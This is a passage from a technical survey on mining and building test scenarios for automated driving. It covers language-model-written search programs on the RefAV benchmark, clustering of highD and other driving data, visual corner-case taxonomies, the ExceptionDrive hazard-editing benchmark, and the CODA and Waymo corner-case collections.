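| Keep only the right class of object, such as "bus" | 19.2 | 21.4 |
| Compare pictures of each road user with the sentence | 17.2 | 24.6 |
| Give GPT-5 the tracks and map and let it work out the rest | 37.2 | – |
| RefProg | 50.1 | 64.8 |
| Best challenge entry | 53.4 | – |

Comparing pictures with the sentence scored slightly lower than using only the object's class when the tracks were automatic, and slightly higher when they were annotated. Both scores are low because each picture showed one road user at one moment, with too little context to show how it was interacting with other road users.

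GPT-5 did much better, partly because it wrote its own code to analyze the tracks. The 13-point gap between it and RefProg overstates the value of the ready-made functions, because RefProg scored 50.1 with a different language model writing its programs. With GPT-5 writing them, RefProg scored 42.3, only about 5 points more than GPT-5 working alone.

Perfect tracks raise RefProg's score by 14.7 points but still leave it 35.2 points short of 100. Most of that shortfall must come from programs that don't match the sentence. The tracker scored 74.4 on ordinary HOTA, which covers all road users, so a perfect program using its tracks might score near 74, a gain of about 24 points. In this benchmark, language errors therefore lower the score more than tracking errors do, although neither effect is small.

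The challenge entries mostly focused on improving the programs. The winning team had the language model consider all the descriptions together and used a second model to debug the code. Chen and Greer (2025), in *Technical Report for Argoverse2 Scenario Mining Challenges on Iterative Error Correction*, describe the runner-up, which scored 52.4. When a program crashed, their system returned the error message to the model for another attempt. It also gave the model clearer explanations of the spatial functions. Both teams gained only two or three points over RefProg. On the final leaderboard from Davidson and colleagues, the winner was slightly worse than RefProg at deciding whether a log contained the scenario, with a balanced accuracy of 66.3% against 68.3%, where chance is 50%.

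### Programs that run but find the wrong thing

RefProg's more serious errors are in programs that run without crashing. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of programs that crashed rose from 0.5% to 2.9%, but the score also rose, from 46.1 to 50.1.

| Description | What the program looked for | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycles in front of the car | Cars behind bicycles | The arrangement is right, but the program returns the cars |
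| Car following a bicyclist | A moving car behind a moving bicycle in the same lane | They may be travelling in opposite directions |
| Bicycles travelling against traffic | Bicycles heading the opposite way to the ego vehicle | Most may be riding correctly on the other side of the road |
| Vehicle starting to change lanes but then going back | A vehicle accelerating to the left and to the right at the same instant | Nothing can do both at once |

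The first three errors appeared while the group was building RefAV, and people corrected them. RefProg makes similar mistakes, but it runs its programs without a human check.

The last error is partly due to the functions. Their "and" requires both conditions to hold at the same moment, and none of them is equivalent to "until" or "eventually", the temporal operators that the cut-in formula needed. An aborted lane change is a near miss that testers would want to find, but it is hard to describe with these functions because it depends on the order of events.

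Cause and effect are harder still to identify. *SMc2f* (Chen and Greer, 2026) gives the example "a truck cuts off a car, causing the car to brake abruptly". A program can find a car that brakes just after a truck moves in front of it, but the driver may have braked for a red light. NVIDIA's *AV Causal Scenario Retrieval Challenge* focuses on such causal links between road users, their actions and their surroundings.

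### Lower scores in 2026

The winner of the 2026 challenge scored 38.50, well below RefProg's score in 2025. The 2026 leaderboard in *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (Deng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) includes two baselines: RefProg, with 26.27, and SM-Agent, the 2025 winner, with 23.25. Both systems' scores had roughly halved in a year, so the test must have changed.

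Neither Cao and colleagues nor Deng and colleagues explain the change, and both still describe 10,000 queries on 1,000 logs. On the validation logs, a separate set for development, SMc2f reports a score of 40.17 from running RefProg with automatic tracks from the Le3DE2E tracker, apparently with Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the programs. Cao and colleagues ran a similar baseline with the same tracker and language model and got 21.32. A different tracker or a weaker model is therefore unlikely to explain the change. New descriptions, new labels or a new way of calculating the score are more likely explanations.

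Cao and colleagues sorted all the descriptions to see which functions were missing, then added functions for U-turns, three-point turns, parking, traffic lights, colours and objects attached to vehicles. These additions are some evidence of harder descriptions, since there would have been less need for them if almost all the descriptions still came from the original 28 functions.

However, RefProg's balanced accuracy in identifying which logs contained the scenario did not fall. It was 68.3% in 2025 and 70.5% in 2026, while the HOTA-Temporal score nearly halved. Much harder descriptions should have lowered both, so a change in the scoring may partly explain the difference. For example, Cao and colleagues describe calculating a score for each description. If the 2025 evaluation pooled all the descriptions instead, common and easy scenarios would have counted for more in that year's score.

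Whatever the cause, scores from the two years can't be compared directly. The best entry scored 6% higher than RefProg in 2025 and 47% higher in 2026. The entries seem to have improved considerably, although the harder test may also have suited RefProg less.

### What the 2026 entries added

AutoMine, which placed third, came from the electric-car division of the Chinese company Xiaomi. Cao and colleagues measured its score on the validation logs after adding each part.

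| Version | HOTA-Temporal |
|---|---|
| One program per description, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.14 |
| With repaired tracks | 24.04 |
| With better atomic functions, including functions that use images | 31.46 |
| With feedback from running the program | 33.96 |
| With reworded descriptions | 34.99 |

The functions made the biggest difference. AutoMine's motion functions combine evidence from several frames, so a single bad measurement matters less. Its image functions use a vision-language model, Qwen3.5-27B, to identify things that tracks leave out, such as the weather. This meant the system could handle the rain in the left-turn query. For questions about a particular road user, the system draws a box around that road user in the full image instead of cropping it, so the surroundings stay visible.

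Unlike the error messages of 2025, this feedback can help correct programs that run but return the wrong results. AutoMine tries a program on some of the logs and gives the language model a summary of which kinds of road user it found, where they were and how many logs gave no result. If a description is about pedestrians and the summary lists cars, the program has probably reversed a relation.

This feedback may work less well for rare scenarios. AutoMine treats a program that finds nothing as a sign that its thresholds may be too strict. Loosening them is often right in RefAV, where about four-fifths of the queries have a match. But when a scenario almost never happens, finding nothing may be correct, and looser thresholds would then only add false alarms.

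Deng and colleagues relied more heavily on agents, using the coding agent Claude Code with the Chinese language model GLM 5.1. The agent looked up the functions it needed and wrote a program, which a second session checked for reversed relations, missing conditions and unrealistic thresholds. A vision-language model then looked at frames from the log and judged whether the event had occurred. If it answered no, the system discarded everything the program had found in that log.

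This entry scored 27.91, only 1.6 points above RefProg. Although the last check was meant to remove false results, balanced accuracy for whole logs was 69.3%, slightly below RefProg's 70.5%, possibly because the vision-language model also rejected real events. Deng and colleagues did not test the parts separately, so it is unclear which ones helped. Still, the comparison with AutoMine suggests that improving the functions helps more than using a more elaborate method to write programs with the old ones.

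SMc2f uses images at the start instead. It divides each log into overlapping three-second windows, compares the camera images with the description, and searches only the five windows that match best. It also gives the language model ten similar descriptions with programs known to work, then uses a trained matcher to remove tracks that fit the description poorly. On the validation logs, the image filter raised RefProg's score from 40.17 to 48.30, the examples raised it to 51.25, and the matcher raised it to 53.12. These scores appear to be on the older scale, so they do not show that SMc2f would have beaten the 2026 winner. They do suggest that comparing images with text is useful for finding the relevant moments in a log, although it was poor at picking out road users.

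### Searching a fleet's recordings

In an earlier version of their paper, Davidson and colleagues said that tracking and running the programs were both "prohibitively slow", though easy to divide among many computers. Chen and Greer found that RefProg with Gemini 2.5 Pro took 42.7 seconds to search one log for one description on a single graphics processor, while SMc2f took 24.4 seconds. The log lasts about 15 seconds, so both systems run slower than real time.

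A fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would produce 2.4 million such logs daily. At 24.4 seconds per log, searching one day's driving for one description would take about 680 processors running for 24 hours. This estimate is probably too high, because the 24.4 seconds seems to include the time to write the program, which a company would do once per description rather than once per log.

RefProg needs one program per description, however many logs it searches, so its language model fees don't grow with the number of logs. Writing the programs for the test set with GPT-5 cost about $14. Giving GPT-5 the tracks and maps directly cost about $78 for 150 logs, or 52 cents per log, which would come to over a million dollars a day for the invented fleet. Image functions like AutoMine's also have to run on every log with a possible match, so it makes sense to narrow the search first with track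 functions, which take little computation.

False alarms may be a bigger obstacle than computing costs. The highest balanced accuracy for whole logs on the 2026 leaderboard was about 81%. Suppose a system correctly classifies 80% of logs with a scenario and 80% of logs without it, and the scenario occurs in one log in a thousand. In 100,000 logs, it would find 80 of the 100 real cases and report nearly 20,000 false ones. An engineer would have to review about 250 false alarms for every real case found.

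## Grouping scenarios without naming them first: segmentation and clustering

Searching by rule or by sentence finds only scenarios that somebody has thought of. In clustering, a program groups recorded scenarios by similarity, and people then work out what each group has in common. VistaScenario clusters scenarios by Graph-DTW distance, but only to find the outliers within each interaction type. The methods below are used to find the groups themselves, since each group could be a scenario category that belongs on a test list.

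### Deriving scenario types from highD

In industry, experts usually write the list of scenario types. Hauer, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Clustering Traffic Scenarios Using Mental Models as Little as Possible*, warn that experts may overlook a type or divide up traffic unsuitably. The group, mostly at the Technical University of Munich, tried to derive the types from highD with as few human assumptions as possible. Each scenario is one car's whole passage through the drone's view, a straight 420-metre stretch of motorway that takes about 8 to 12 seconds to cross.

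1. **Describe.** The program considers up to eight vehicles around the ego vehicle and records how far away each one is, lengthwise and sideways, in every frame. This gives 16 series of numbers. It ignores vehicles more than 60 metres away and writes zero for an empty position.
2. **Normalise.** It subtracts each series' average and divides by its standard deviation, which keeps the shape of the curve and removes its size.
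3. **Compare.** Dynamic time warping gives a distance between the matching series of every two drives. The list of a drive's distances to all the drives then becomes its description. With 346 drives, that is 346 × 16 = 5,536 numbers.
4. **Compress.** Principal component analysis, which looks for the combinations of numbers that vary most, cuts this to 15 numbers and keeps 95% of the variation.
5. **Group.** The k-means algorithm places k centres among the drives, assigns each drive to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its drives, and repeats until the groups settle.

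A person or an algorithm has to choose k, the number of groups, and a common guide is the silhouette score. A drive's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other drives in its group and b is its average distance to the drives in the nearest other group. Scores near 1 mean compact, well-separated groups. The average score was highest at k = 2, but that grouping mostly separated cars in the left lane from cars in the right lane, which is correct but useless for testing.

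Hauer and colleagues therefore used inertia, the sum of the squared distances from each drive to its cluster's centre. Inertia falls as the number of clusters, k, grows, and the "elbow" is the point after which adding clusters reduces it only slightly. Automatic elbow detection gave 57 clusters for 346 drives on a two-lane road and 78 for 414 drives on a three-lane road.

The group then inspected the clusters by hand and found 38 different scenario types among the 57 clusters and 67 among the 78. In one cluster, the ego vehicle drives in the left lane with another vehicle behind it, passes a vehicle to its right and moves in ahead of that vehicle. Nobody had to write a rule to define this sensible, quite specific category.

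Hauer and colleagues argue that the method could find scenario types that experts had missed, but they report no comparison with an expert list, so whether it did is unknown. One could check by labelling the 760 drives with an existing catalogue and looking for clusters whose drives fit none of its categories. But the clusters contain only five or six drives on average, so an apparently new type might be based on very few drives.

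The group also acknowledges that human assumptions remain. *Clustering of the Scenario Space for the Assessment of Automated Driving* (Kerber, Wagner and colleagues, 2020) used the same dataset and a similar eight-vehicle model, but included vehicles up to 100 metres ahead and 50 metres behind. It therefore counts a car 80 metres ahead as part of the scenario, which the other study does not.

### Ten drives, grouped in different ways

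The choice of distance measure can matter even more. Suppose ten cars each follow another car, and the gap changes steadily between the two values in the table. One measure compares the gaps in metres, while the other compares only the shape of how the gaps change over time, after the normalisation in step 2.

| Drive | Gap at start and end | Two groups, by metres | Two groups, by shape |
|---|---|---|---|
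| 1 | 55 → 42 m | Far | Closing |
| 2 | 48 → 36 m | Far | Closing |
| 3 | 45 → 38 m | Far | Closing |
| 4 | 38 → 46 m | Far | Opening |
| 5 | 40 → 50 m | Far | Opening |
| 6 | 14 → 8 m | Near | Closing |
| 7 | 12 → 6 m | Near | Closing |
| 8 | 15 → 3 m | Near | Closing |
| 9 | 8 → 14 m | Near | Opening |
| 10 | 6 → 13 m | Near | Opening |

A tester would most want drive 8, which ends with the ego vehicle 3 metres behind the car ahead. Normalisation makes it identical to drive 1, so clustering by shape cannot separate the two, however many clusters are used.

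Measuring in metres helps k-means isolate drive 8, but only with six clusters. With four, k-means produces far-closing, far-opening, near-closing and near-opening groups, and puts drive 8 with drives 6 and 7. The fifth cluster goes to drive 1, which is harmless but lies further from its neighbours than drive 8 does. The elbow method would probably stop well before six, because inertia falls from about 6,200 with one cluster to 461 with two, and then only to 228, 101, 36 and 23 with three to six.

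### Where to cut a long drive

Hauer and colleagues did not have to choose where to cut their drone data into scenarios, because the edges of the drone's view set where each one started and ended. But a test car's log can run for hundreds of kilometres, and the right place to cut it depends on what the engineers are testing.

Langner, Grolig and colleagues (2019) were testing a cruise control that adapts its speed to the road ahead, so in *Logical Scenario Derivation by Clustering Dynamic-Length-Segments Extracted from Real-World-Driving-Data* they split the driving log where the road changes. They convert the log from time to distance, with one reading every 2 metres, so that a bend looks the same at any speed. A new segment starts when the street type, speed limit or surroundings (urban, rural or motorway) change, and where a bend begins or ends. To find bends, they add up the changes of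 direction along the route. This total rises quickly in a bend and hardly at all on a straight, so a change in its slope marks the start or end of a bend.

Ten features describe each segment, including its length, slope, curviness, average speed and number of braking manoeuvres. The program then sorted the segments from 115 drives (8,432 kilometres) into 24 clusters with k-medoids, a relative of k-means that uses a real segment as the centre of each cluster. One cluster contains steep roads with strong bends, and another contains long, straight stretches of motorway. Adding up the kilometres in each cluster shows which kinds of road the test drives have covered too little. However, other traffic has little influence on the clustering. A cut-in on a straight motorway might register as one braking manoeuvre and would probably stay in the motorway cluster.

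Wang and Zhao (2017), in *Extracting Traffic Primitives Directly from Naturalistically Logged Data for Self-Driving Applications*, used a statistical model to identify which changes matter. The model assumes that traffic is always in one of several hidden states, each with its own typical pattern of speeds and distances. The program infers which state best explains each moment and cuts the data wherever the state changes, producing segments called "traffic primitives". The number of states doesn't have to be fixed beforehand, because the model can add more as the data require. The model is also biased toward staying in the same state, which prevents cuts at every brief fluctuation in the measurements.

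The recordings came from cars in Michigan with a camera that tracked up to five vehicles ahead. For ten cars, each with 17 to 52 minutes of data, the program found 15 to 31 kinds of primitive per car. The average length of a primitive ranged from 1.6 to 5.2 seconds across the cars. Some of the cuts may have little to do with traffic, because a vehicle's measurements jumped to zero whenever the camera lost it. Wang and Zhao concede that the primitives are not fully interpretable.

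A follow-up paper, *Understanding V2V Driving Scenarios through Traffic Primitives* (Wang, Zhang and Zhao, 2018), split 976 encounters between two vehicles into 4,126 primitives and used k-means to sort the primitives into 20 clusters. In one cluster, both vehicles stand still. The movements in another come mainly from drift in the GPS positions, a sensor fault that the algorithm grouped as a category of traffic and that only a person could recognize.

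A much simpler method uses only speed. Han, Karbowski and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and Analyzing Real-World Driving Data*, find the peaks and troughs in a car's speed, keep those where the speed changes by more than 5 m/s, and split the data there. A car that slows from 15 to 8 m/s and returns to 15 counts as braking and accelerating, but one that slows only to 11 m/s counts as still cruising. The program then gives each piece one of six labels that people chose in advance, such as "cruising" or "braking, stop and acceleration", so only the boundaries come from the data.

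This method needs no camera or map, and the group applied it to over a million kilometres driven by Hyundai customers. It found 416,133 cases in which a driver braked and then accelerated again without stopping. But the speed curve doesn't show why a driver braked, so a sharp bend and a child running into the road can produce the same label. A swerve at constant speed doesn't appear in the speed curve.

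### Letting a neural network choose the features

A neural network can learn features from the data, so researchers don't have to pick them by hand. Roßberg and colleagues did this with 16,768 lane-change scenarios from highD. Their network compresses each scenario into a list of numbers, replaces that list with the nearest of 64 standard lists, and reconstructs the vehicles' movements from it. Training adjusts the compression and the standard lists to make the reconstruction more accurate. Scenarios that share a standard list form a cluster.

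The group then tested whether the clusters reflected anything important. It took 50 scenarios and added a distant vehicle that drove steadily and had no effect on the ego vehicle. A good grouping should ignore such a vehicle, but only 6.8% of the altered scenarios stayed in their original cluster. The share rose to 56.8% when the group also trained the network to predict the ego vehicle's manoeuvre and a score for how strongly each neighbour affected it. An irrelevant vehicle therefore still moved more than four in ten scenarios to another cluster. The improvement also came from expert knowledge, which clustering was meant to make less necessary.

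Researchers also have to choose the number of categories when they use a network. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, tried 64, 128 and 256. With more categories, scenarios resembled their category's standard example more closely, but more of the categories were rare. More meaningful categories should have improved predictions of whether the car would change lane, but accuracy stayed about the same. They conclude that there is no reliable measure of the best number.

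### What happens to rare scenarios

Most driving is uneventful, and this affects every method that learns from frequencies. In the Hyundai data, situations with a TTC below 5.5 seconds made up less than 3% of the distance driven. On motorways, most vehicles hardly change speed or direction. Roßberg and colleagues blame this imbalance for the poor result they got when they split recordings wherever a car's cluster changed. This method found 86 of the 119 changes in behaviour that people had marked and reported 199 false ones, while written rules found 109 and reported 38 false ones.

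K-means and k-medoids put every scenario into some cluster, so a rare one usually ends up among common ones that vaguely resemble it. The smallest of the 20 clusters in the Michigan follow-up held about 3% of the primitives, or roughly 126, so something that happened ten times had no cluster of its own. Common types can also take up several clusters, and Hauer and colleagues give this as the reason their 57 clusters represented only 38 types.

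Density-based methods such as DBSCAN can label rare scenarios as noise, which makes them easy to retrieve but leaves them uncategorized. Hauer and colleagues tried density-based clustering and found the results hard to interpret. No method can form a cluster from a scenario type that the recording doesn't contain, although statistics can help estimate how much is missing.

### Judging clusters when there is no correct answer

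The silhouette score and the elbow method measure how neatly the data fall into groups, so they can favour a trivial grouping such as left lane and right lane. They can also leave out the hardest cases. *Exploring Semantic Clustering and Similarity Search for Heterogeneous Traffic Scenario Graphs* (Mütsch, Zipfl and colleagues, 2025) clustered nuPlan scenarios with a density-based method and calculated the silhouette score only for those assigned to a cluster, so a program could raise the score by discarding unusual scenarios.

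Another option is to use labels from elsewhere. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) used three known types of collision to compare two ways of clustering. Purity, the share of cases that match the main type in their cluster, was 0.58 with the raw measurements and 0.99 with features from a neural network. This is good evidence that the network's features separate those three types. But this kind of test favors clusters that reproduce existing categories. A cluster that correctly grouped a new type of scenario from cases with different existing labels would have low purity and count as a failure.

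Many researchers check clusters by looking at them. Langner and colleagues had no labels, so they showed six random segments from each of three clusters. One segment that was not on a motorway had ended up in the motorway cluster because the electronic map's road classification was outdated. Inspection works well for catching errors like this, but it is weaker evidence that the clusters are meaningful, because people can find a common theme in almost any six examples, especially if they chose the features themselves. Asking outsiders to spot a segment inserted from another cluster would be a harder test.

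Clusters and distances can be useful without names. *AXE* (2026), a technical report on an entry in a simulated driving challenge, describes choosing new training clips that are far from those already used but close to those on which the system failed. One can judge this choice by whether the system then fails less often. For a test collection, an equivalent check would run the same driving software on every scenario in a cluster. If the software passes half of them and crashes in the rest, one representative per cluster is not enough. Neither Hauer and colleagues nor Langner and colleagues report this check.

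## Corner cases in what the cameras see: from taxonomies to ExceptionDrive

Clustering can find kinds of scenario that nobody has named, but only if they appear in the data, which for most methods so far consist of tracks. A mattress that has fallen off a lorry is missing from the tracks unless the tracking software has a category for it. A person in a costume is recorded as an ordinary pedestrian, or not at all if the software fails to recognise them. When low sun blinds a car's camera for two seconds, a drone's tracks of the same road are unaffected. Tracks may show that a driver swerved but not why, and a search for extreme interactions between vehicles finds nothing if nobody reacted.

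Measures such as TTC depend on annotated outlines, but some hazards have no clear outline to annotate. The supplement to *WOD-E2E* (2026), a paper on a Waymo dataset, gives the example of a flock of birds.

### From dead pixels to hidden pedestrians

In 2020, Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues published a taxonomy of visual corner cases with five levels, ordered by how hard they should be for software to detect. They added examples in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021). Heidecker and colleagues extended the taxonomy beyond cameras to radar and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances) in *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (2021). They grouped the levels into layers and added a "method layer" for failures that come from the model itself. The table follows the summary of their layers in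 *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021).

| Level | What is unusual | Example | Layer in the extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Part or all of the image is faulty | The camera has fallen down and some pixels are dead | Sensor |
| Domain | The surroundings look different everywhere | A car from continental Europe drives in Great Britain, where traffic keeps left | Content |
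| Object | The model does not know the object | A bear stands in a residential street | Content |
| Scene | Familiar objects are in an unusual place or number | A tree lies across a street after a storm | Content |
| Scenario | The situation develops unusually or dangerously over time | A person steps out from behind a parked construction trailer | Temporal |
| (No equivalent) | The model reaches its limits | The training data were incomplete | Method |

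A corner case's level is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Glare is in the lowest level but can completely hide a pedestrian, while the highest level includes harmless cases, such as an open railway crossing that was not in the model's training data.

Scenario-level cases are harder to detect because a single image may not contain them. Bogdoll and colleagues show three frames of a junction in which a turning car briefly hides a pedestrian. Software that saw only the middle frame would miss the pedestrian. Tracks are useful for such cases, and *Space, Time, and Interaction*, by Rösch, Heidecker and colleagues, provides a separate taxonomy for trajectory datasets.

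A taxonomy like this can organise a collection, but it does not define a test. The ego vehicle may have to stop for a parked lorry, or only steer around it, depending on the space in the next lane.

### Painting a hazard into a real scene

*ExceptionDrive* (2026), by Luo, Sun and colleagues, therefore classifies hazards by what the car has to do about them. It defines 21 tasks in six families: sudden emergence, lane blockage, conflicts over a gap, signals and rules, intersections, and damaged road surfaces. Each task specifies where the hazard may appear and which responses are acceptable, such as stopping, yielding or driving around it.

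The group added these hazards to 850 scenes from nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving filmed by several cameras at once, instead of searching for recordings of them. A vision-language model checked all 17,850 combinations of scene and task and selected 3,446 as suitable. For each, it also chose where to put the hazard and wrote instructions for an image editor, which changed only that part of the picture in every camera view where the hazard should be visible. A second automatic check tested whether the hazard was correct, plausible and consistent between cameras, and kept 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes. People inspected 168 of these pairs and rejected five. At that rate, about 95 of the 3,181 pairs are faulty, too few to affect the main results.

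A planner is the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path for the next few seconds. Each planner in the experiment received both versions of a scene, with the same navigation command and record of the car's past movement. Any difference between the two paths it chose should therefore come from the edit.

The recorded driver's path cannot serve as the right answer, because it may run straight through the new hazard. Luo and colleagues instead mark a four-sided area on the ground that the car must not enter. They compare it with the strip of road that the car would cover if it followed the planned path. The unsafe rate is the share of scenes in which the two overlap. The main score, hazard clearance compliance (HCC), also takes account of near misses:

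HCC = average of (1 − u) × min(d / d_safe, 1),

where u is 1 if the car enters the area and 0 if it does not, d is the smallest distance between the car and the area, and d_safe is the required clearance. If the required clearance were 1 metre, a path that passed 40 centimetres from the hazard would score 0.4. A path that touched it would score 0, and one that stayed 3 metres away would score 1.

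### What seven planners did

The last column below, calculated from the two before it, gives the average share of the required clearance that a planner kept when it stayed out of the area.

| Planner | Average change of path | Unsafe rate | HCC | Clearance kept when it stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 1.57 m | 78.1% | 21.0% | 96% |
| Impromptu VLA | 2.20 m | 78.9% | 19.6% | 93% |
| LightEMMA | 1.68 m | 79.5% | 18.7% | 91% |
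| VAD | 1.68 m | 80.3% | 13.9% | 70% |
| AutoVLA | 1.97 m | 81.9% | 10.4% | 57% |
| OmniDrive | 1.40 m | 83.4% | 9.5% | 57% |
| DrivoR | 1.25 m | 92.1% | 4.9% | 62% |

All seven planners entered the forbidden area in more than three-quarters of the scenes. ST-P3, the oldest (2022), performed best. The planners did react to the edits, shifting their paths by 1.25 to 2.20 metres on average, mostly lengthwise. But Impromptu VLA, which changed its path the most, was not the safest, and the average doesn't show whether a planner braked or accelerated.

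DrivoR may have done poorly because it compresses each camera image into 16 short summaries before it evaluates any path. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *GGDriver* that such compression can easily lose a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, who covers only a tiny part of the image. Their planner proposes several paths, then reprocesses the parts of the image that each path would cross at full resolution. It outperformed DrivoR in other tests, and running it on ExceptionDrive would show whether compression is also the problem there.

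The unsafe rates probably overstate the danger. The forbidden area stays fixed throughout the plan, so a car that waited for a pedestrian to cross and then drove over the same spot would count as unsafe. Some hazards may also be impossible to avoid, because the published screening criteria include road layout, space and occlusion but not the car's speed. A car travelling at 10 m/s needs more than 8 metres to stop, even if it immediately brakes at 6 m/s². Luo and colleagues describe their scores as measures of local compliance, not of safety over a whole drive.

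The main results lack two controls that would make the figures easier to interpret. One is the unsafe rate of the original paths, which would show how many hazards a planner could avoid without changing its path. The other is a harmless edit, such as a plastic bag on the pavement. If planners changed their paths as much for the bag as for the hazards, they would be reacting to the editing.

In a further experiment, a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, chose one of five strategies, such as slowing down or yielding. Its choice was acceptable in 51.9% of cases, and in 70.7% when a second model gave it a written reminder about the hazard in view. The reminder also reduced the share of responses that were not cautious enough from 45.5% to 29.2%. This suggests that the model sometimes fails because it doesn't check for the hazard. But the second model had the list of hazards used to build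 the test, so the reminder may be less useful for a hazard that isn't on the list.

### Corner cases found in recordings

*CODA* (2022) is an early collection of real events, for which Li, Chen and colleagues selected 1,500 images from three public datasets. To qualify, an object had to be in the vehicle's way, or about to be, and unfamiliar, either because its class was unusual or because it was an odd example of a common class.

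ONCE, the largest dataset, has a million scenes. A program grouped its lidar points into objects and removed buildings, vegetation and other background. It then ran an existing object detector and discarded everything the detector recognised. About 10% of the scenes remained, and people kept 1,057 of them, roughly 0.1% of the original million.

The best detector of the time had a recall of 12.8% on CODA, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how closely its box must fit the object. At the loosest requirement, it found 23.2% of the objects. On ordinary images from the dataset it was trained on, its average recall was 40.4%.

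Waymo's collection consists of 4,021 driving segments of 20 seconds each. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how they were selected, using written rules and searches by Google's Gemini model. The rules used automatic labels for objects, maps and movements to find events such as cyclists losing control or debris on the road. Gemini looked for rare objects, which went into a category called "Spotlight". In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers accepted about 30% of what it found. That leaves about 0.03% of the driving, or one mile in 3,100. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the page for its public challenge, gives 0.003%, but the mileage figures support the higher number. Neither figure counts events that both the rules and Gemini missed.

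A planner proposes a path for the next five seconds, starting at the critical moment. People have rated three possible paths from 0 to 10, and the planner's path receives the rating of whichever one it stays close to. For a car doing at least 11 m/s, it must be within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, with wider limits after five. The score falls steeply outside these limits. A path 1.2 metres to the side of one rated 10 scores 10 × 0.1^0.2, or about 6.3, at three seconds. The final score is the average of the scores at three and five seconds, with a minimum of 4.

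Waymo checked this score in a simulator where other road users could react. The best-scoring path was also the best in simulation 82% of the time, compared with 51% for the usual measure, distance from the recorded path.

Scores on this dataset are now clustered near the highest that seems achievable. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) won the 2025 challenge with 7.99. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reported 8.135 in October 2026, and GGDriver reached 8.11 the following month. The paths the recorded vehicles took score only 8.13, although Rowe and colleagues calculated that figure on the validation scenes, not the hidden test scenes.

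A planner can match the recorded driving without handling all these events well. No scene can score below 4, so a planner with perfect scores in two-thirds of the scenes and the minimum in the rest would still average 8. Results by category are more informative. *NoRD* (2026), a planner that averaged 7.71, scored 8.31 on single-lane manoeuvres, 7.70 on debris and only 6.53 on Spotlight.

The two planners also rank differently on the two benchmarks. In Sun and colleagues' comparison on Waymo's data, DrivoR scored 7.78 and AutoVLA 7.56. On ExceptionDrive, AutoVLA stayed out of the forbidden area more than twice as often as DrivoR. Sun and colleagues trained their own copy of DrivoR, so the versions are not identical, but a good score on one set of corner cases doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

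### Whether a corner case belongs to the world or to the system

Traffic cones and barriers, which are familiar to any driver, make up most of the objects in CODA. They counted as unfamiliar because CODA's list of common classes came from a dataset with labels only for pedestrians, cyclists and four kinds of vehicle. Much of CODA would be routine for a detector trained to recognise cones.

Even early definitions depended on the system to some extent. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019), by Bolte and colleagues, requires a relevant object in a relevant location that is "non-predictable", and what is predictable depends on the program making the prediction. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, go all the way. For them, a sensor reading x with the correct label y is a corner case if

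P(x, y) ≈ 0,

where P is the distribution of the training data. Once developers add foggy images to the training data, such fog is no longer a corner case. Schmidt and colleagues point out that lists of examples lead to contradictions. Breitenstein and colleagues, for instance, include a rush-hour traffic jam, yet Schmidt and colleagues note that the existing systems from BMW and Daimler that drive without constant supervision work only in traffic jams.

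This definition is precise, but it does not take danger into account. An unfamiliar advertisement beside the road would qualify, while a child running out from behind a parked car would not if the training data contained enough similar cases. Schmidt and colleagues accept that such cases call for careful driving as well as recognition, and leave them to future work. The definition also excludes things the model has seen many times, though it can still fail on them.

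It seems best to record the event separately from the failure. How often fallen trees block the road has nothing to do with software, but whether a car drives into one can depend on the version of its planner. A collection that records only failures becomes outdated when the model improves. CODA has a worse problem because it excludes the objects that one detector recognised in 2022. A newer detector might miss some of those objects, and testing it on CODA wouldn't reveal this.

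Waymo chose its events by type rather than by model failure, so they should stay relevant for longer, but their difficulty still varies between models. Rowe and colleagues trained one version of Poutine only on ordinary driving in Japan. It scored 7.74 on Waymo's validation scenes, against 8.12 for the version also trained on Waymo's rare events. The same kind of model with no driving training scored 5.59, so by this measure most of the improvement came from training on ordinary driving.

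### Real events or controlled ones

An event found in recorded driving data has realistic light, movement and sensor noise, and other drivers respond to it. If a tree has fallen, the cars ahead may already be braking. In an edited scene, they carry on as if the road were clear, so the planner loses a clue it would normally have. The edits also change only the camera images, so a planner that used lidar as well would receive conflicting data from the two sensors.

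But an event found in recorded driving has no matching version without the hazard. If a planner slows down near a fallen tree, it may be reacting to the tree or to the bend behind it. ExceptionDrive can separate these explanations, and it can put the same hazard in hundreds of streets. It cannot show how often the hazard occurs in real driving, because the frequencies in the collection depend on which edits the scenes allowed. Signal and rule conflicts, for example, make up only 3.6% of the collection because few scenes had a suitable junction.

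The limits of the models that helped build CODA and ExceptionDrive also affected what each collection contains, in opposite ways. CODA's detector removed the objects it could recognise, which made the collection harder. ExceptionDrive's reviewer had to recognise a hazard before approving it, so the collection probably contains few hazards that would confuse a vision-language model. The edited pairs are better for finding out what a planner ignores. But engineers should look for the same failure in real recordings before they redesign the planner, much as Kim and colleagues proposed for failures in a simulator.

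## Making rare events frequent in simulation: the University of Michigan's method

Researchers at the University of Michigan, led by Henry Liu, have developed a simulated test that can be used to estimate a vehicle's crashes per mile on real roads, which nobody can do with a planner's failures on ExceptionDrive. Their simulated traffic is far more dangerous than real traffic, so they correct for the added danger when they calculate the crash rate.

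### The cost of plain simulation

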